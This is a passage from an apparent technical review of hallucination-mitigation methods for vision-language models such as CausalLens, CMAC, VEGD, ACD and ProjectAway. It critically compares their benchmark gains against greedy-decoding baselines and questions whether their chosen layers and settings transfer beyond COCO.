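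On nocaps, the captioning benchmark with Open Images photographs, applying VAF to half the heads barely changes the CIDEr score, which goes from 78.7 to 78.8 for the 7B model and from 82.6 to 82.3 for the 13B. Applying it to all heads lowers the scores to 76.4 and 81.1. Accuracy on the poll was about the same either way, so the poll alone would not have shown this drop. CIDEr does not measure hallucination, so these results show only that VAF does little damage to captions when restricted to half the heads.

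### Choosing heads by their attention

Another approach treats attention heads differently according to what they do. *Intervene-All-Paths* (2025) describes an earlier method that suppresses "lazy" heads, which favour text and still resemble those of the original language model. It also notes that a single mitigation method often performs inconsistently across benchmarks.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalLens*, choose heads by a score for how unevenly they spread their attention. They reason that a head that attends to a few patches is more useful than one that spreads its attention over the whole image. In layers 10 to 20, the method strengthens the visual signal according to this score and subtracts the states of the system prompt's tokens, which attract over 60% of the attention. It does not change the user's instruction. A number $\lambda$ sets the overall strength.

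Ji and colleagues use "causal" to mean that they change the model's computation. They select the heads with a statistical rule and use ablation tests, which remove or move parts of the method, to check that the heads matter.

In its supplement, *CausalLens* tests different layers on COCO. In the popular setting, nine choices of middle layers gave accuracies between 87.8% and 88.2%. In the adversarial setting, the paper compares the first, middle and last 30% of layers in three models.

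| Model | Layers 10–20 | First 30% | Middle 30% | Last 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 85.2% | 84.7% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 85.9% | 85.4% | 85.7% | 85.3% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 86.7% | 86.5% | 86.7% | 86.3% |

These F1 scores are all within 0.6 points of the default. Intervening early or late in the model therefore works almost as well as intervening in the middle layers, though Ji and colleagues take the results as support for the middle layers. *ClearSight*, however, reports that amplifying visual attention in early or late layers has little effect. If the useful layers differ between two methods on the same COCO questions, there is little reason to think either choice applies to hallucination in general.

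The strength, $\lambda$, transfers better, at least in a small test. For Qwen2-VL, the best of five values was 0.15 in both COCO's adversarial setting and GQA's random one. *CausalLens* scored 0.2 points above VAF on COCO and 0.7 points above it on GQA. The comparison doesn't include an unmodified model, so we can't tell how much *CausalLens* improves on one in either setting.

*CausalLens* also raised LLaVA-1.5's scores on two parts of MME whose images look quite unlike COCO's. Out of 200, the score for reading text rose from 120.0 to 137.5, and the score for recognizing artworks rose from 118.0 to 126.75. VAF reached 132.5 for text and 121.5 for artworks. However, neither test measures whether the model reports an absent object.

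### Cross-modal attention calibration

In *Cross-Modal Attention Calibration for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine contrastive decoding with a change to the positions of the visual tokens. Their method, CMAC, relies on the fact that an attention weight sets only how much a token contributes, while a separate value vector holds the content.

1. In the reference branch, find the links from the text to the visual tokens whose attention scores are above average.
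2. Keep the weights of these links, but replace the value vectors with their average. The text still attends to the same patches but no longer receives their particular content.
3. Subtract the resulting logits from the normal ones with a contrast strength of 3.
4. In both runs, halve the distance between the visual tokens' positions when the text attends to them.

The last step addresses a bias in how the model encodes position. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that text tokens attend more to the later part of the image sequence, which is closer to the text, and too little to the earlier part.

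They measure their results against a sampling baseline. The first model in their table is the 7B LLaVA-1.5, so its accuracies can be compared with Yin and colleagues' greedy baseline from *The Mirage of Performance Gains*.

| Cell | Sampling | Sampling with CMAC | Greedy, no CMAC | CMAC minus greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 83.3% | 89.2% | 87.1% | +2.1 |
| COCO, popular | 81.9% | 86.9% | 85.8% | +1.1 |
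| COCO, adversarial | 79.0% | 83.2% | 83.6% | −0.4 |
| A-OKVQA, random | 83.5% | 88.5% | 88.6% | −0.1 |
| A-OKVQA, popular | 79.9% | 85.7% | 85.2% | +0.5 |
| A-OKVQA, adversarial | 74.0% | 79.1% | 78.8% | +0.3 |
| GQA, random | 83.7% | 89.5% | 89.4% | +0.1 |
| GQA, popular | 78.2% | 85.5% | 84.0% | +1.5 |
| GQA, adversarial | 75.1% | 81.9% | 80.9% | +1.0 |

On GQA, the gains are 5.8, 7.3 and 6.8 points over sampling, but only 0.1, 1.5 and 1.0 points over greedy decoding. The contrast strength of 3 makes it more likely that the gains over sampling come from less random decoding, because at that strength even a reference branch with no information would have the same effect as cutting the sampling temperature to a quarter.

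A shift towards answering "Yes" explains only part of CMAC's remaining gain on GQA. In the popular setting, CMAC has more hits than the greedy baseline (85.9% vs. 84.8%) and fewer false alarms (14.9% vs. 16.8%). In the adversarial setting, hits rise by 1.7 points and false alarms fall by 0.3. In the random setting, both rise by about three points, and accuracy stays the same.

CMAC's hit rate on COCO is 84.3% in the random setting but 80.5% and 80.3% in the other two, even though all three use the same 1,500 questions. Chance would rarely cause so large a gap. A-OKVQA and GQA have smaller gaps in the same direction, so the random-setting accuracies may be somewhat too high.

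Li, Zhang and colleagues do report greedy results, averaged over the three splits, but their greedy baseline for LLaVA-1.5 is almost the same as their sampling baseline. In the popular setting, the two are 79.7% and 80.0%, while Yin and colleagues' greedy figures average 85.0%. Li, Zhang and colleagues may therefore have used sampling for the greedy baseline by mistake. Greedy decoding and sampling differ more clearly for two other models, and CMAC's greedy gains on these are small, at 0.2 to 1.1 points for InstructBLIP and 0.4 to 1.3 for LLaVA-OneVision. These gains agree well with the corrected figures for LLaVA-1.5.

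Good scores on A-OKVQA and GQA do not test transfer here either. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried different contrast strengths and position scales on the popular questions, and the accuracies in their supplement match the average over all three splits. They therefore chose the settings using results that included A-OKVQA and GQA. They also acknowledge another weakness of the method, that a high attention weight may not mean a visual token matters to the answer.

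### Steering both branches and contrasting attention

Li, Wang and colleagues turned their masking experiment into a decoding method, VEGD. It uses six attention heads in layers 10 to 20 to find a relevant image region, covers that region in the reference branch, and directs attention to it in the last seven layers of both branches. They chose the layer range based on their COCO experiment, and tested different numbers of heads and steered layers on COCO and MME.

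With sampling, VEGD raises LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy from 80.6% to 85.9% on COCO, from 74.8% to 79.4% on A-OKVQA and from 74.0% to 78.3% on GQA. The gain is only slightly smaller outside COCO. On GQA, the published precision and F1 imply that false alarms fell from about 45% to 37%, while hits changed little.

Yet in Yin and colleagues' tests, plain greedy decoding averages 84.2% on A-OKVQA and 84.8% on GQA, well above VEGD. VEGD's plausibility constraint also makes sampling more like greedy decoding than usual, because its threshold of 0.4 removes any answer with a probability below 29%.

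The attention steering accounts for only a small part of the gain. In COCO's adversarial setting, covering the region and combining the two branches raised accuracy from 75.9% to 80.4%, and adding attention steering raised it to 81.4%. There is no such breakdown for A-OKVQA or GQA, so the evidence that the steering works outside COCO is weak.

*Beyond Logits* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) moves the subtraction from the logits to the attention weights. Its method, ACD, compares attention on the normal image with attention on a noisy one. It amplifies the normal weights and subtracts the noisy weights wherever those are higher. The main poll results cover only COCO, but the paper also reports a test on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-5 rated LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at 6.10 out of 10 with ACD using VCD's noise, compared with 4.30 for VCD itself. The comparison leaves out ordinary decoding, so it doesn't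 show whether ACD improves on the unmodified model.

With ordinary VCD, 12.8% of the newer Qwen3-VL-8B model's outputs on POPE and 69.2% on MME were malformed, including endless loops of non-English tokens. ACD produced no malformed outputs. Settings that work for LLaVA-1.5 can therefore fail on a different model even when the images stay the same.

### Removing an object from the image's representation

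Nick Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, who developed the internal-confidence detector, also edit the visual tokens directly. Their method, ProjectAway, treats an object's name as a direction in the model's internal space and removes that direction from each visual token. If $v_i$ is the state of a visual token and $t$ is the vector for the object's name, the edited state is

$$v_i' = v_i - \gamma\,\frac{v_i \cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t$$

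where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the edit. With $\gamma = 1$, the edited token has no component left along $t$. In two dimensions, removing the direction (1, 0) from the token (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). If the model then stops mentioning the object but still describes everything else, the removed component probably helped to produce the word.

This kind of edit is a more specific test than amplifying all visual attention, because its predicted effect is on one object at a time. It should also be easier to apply to a new set of objects, since the direction comes from the object's name and needs no labelled photographs. But the researchers tested hallucination on COCO images, so it is unclear whether the same layers and strengths would work for objects outside COCO's categories, such as lamps or ptarmigans.

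An automatic version would also need a way to choose which objects to remove. Internal confidence is less accurate on Objects365 than on COCO, at least by the available labels, so the edits would probably erase more real objects or leave more hallucinated ones. A fair test on Objects365 would keep the COCO settings, edit both real and hallucinated objects, and include a random direction of equal strength as a control. *ClearSight* and Li, Zhang and colleagues' work on CMAC also include no test on Objects365, and neither applies a set of heads chosen on COCO unchanged to other images.
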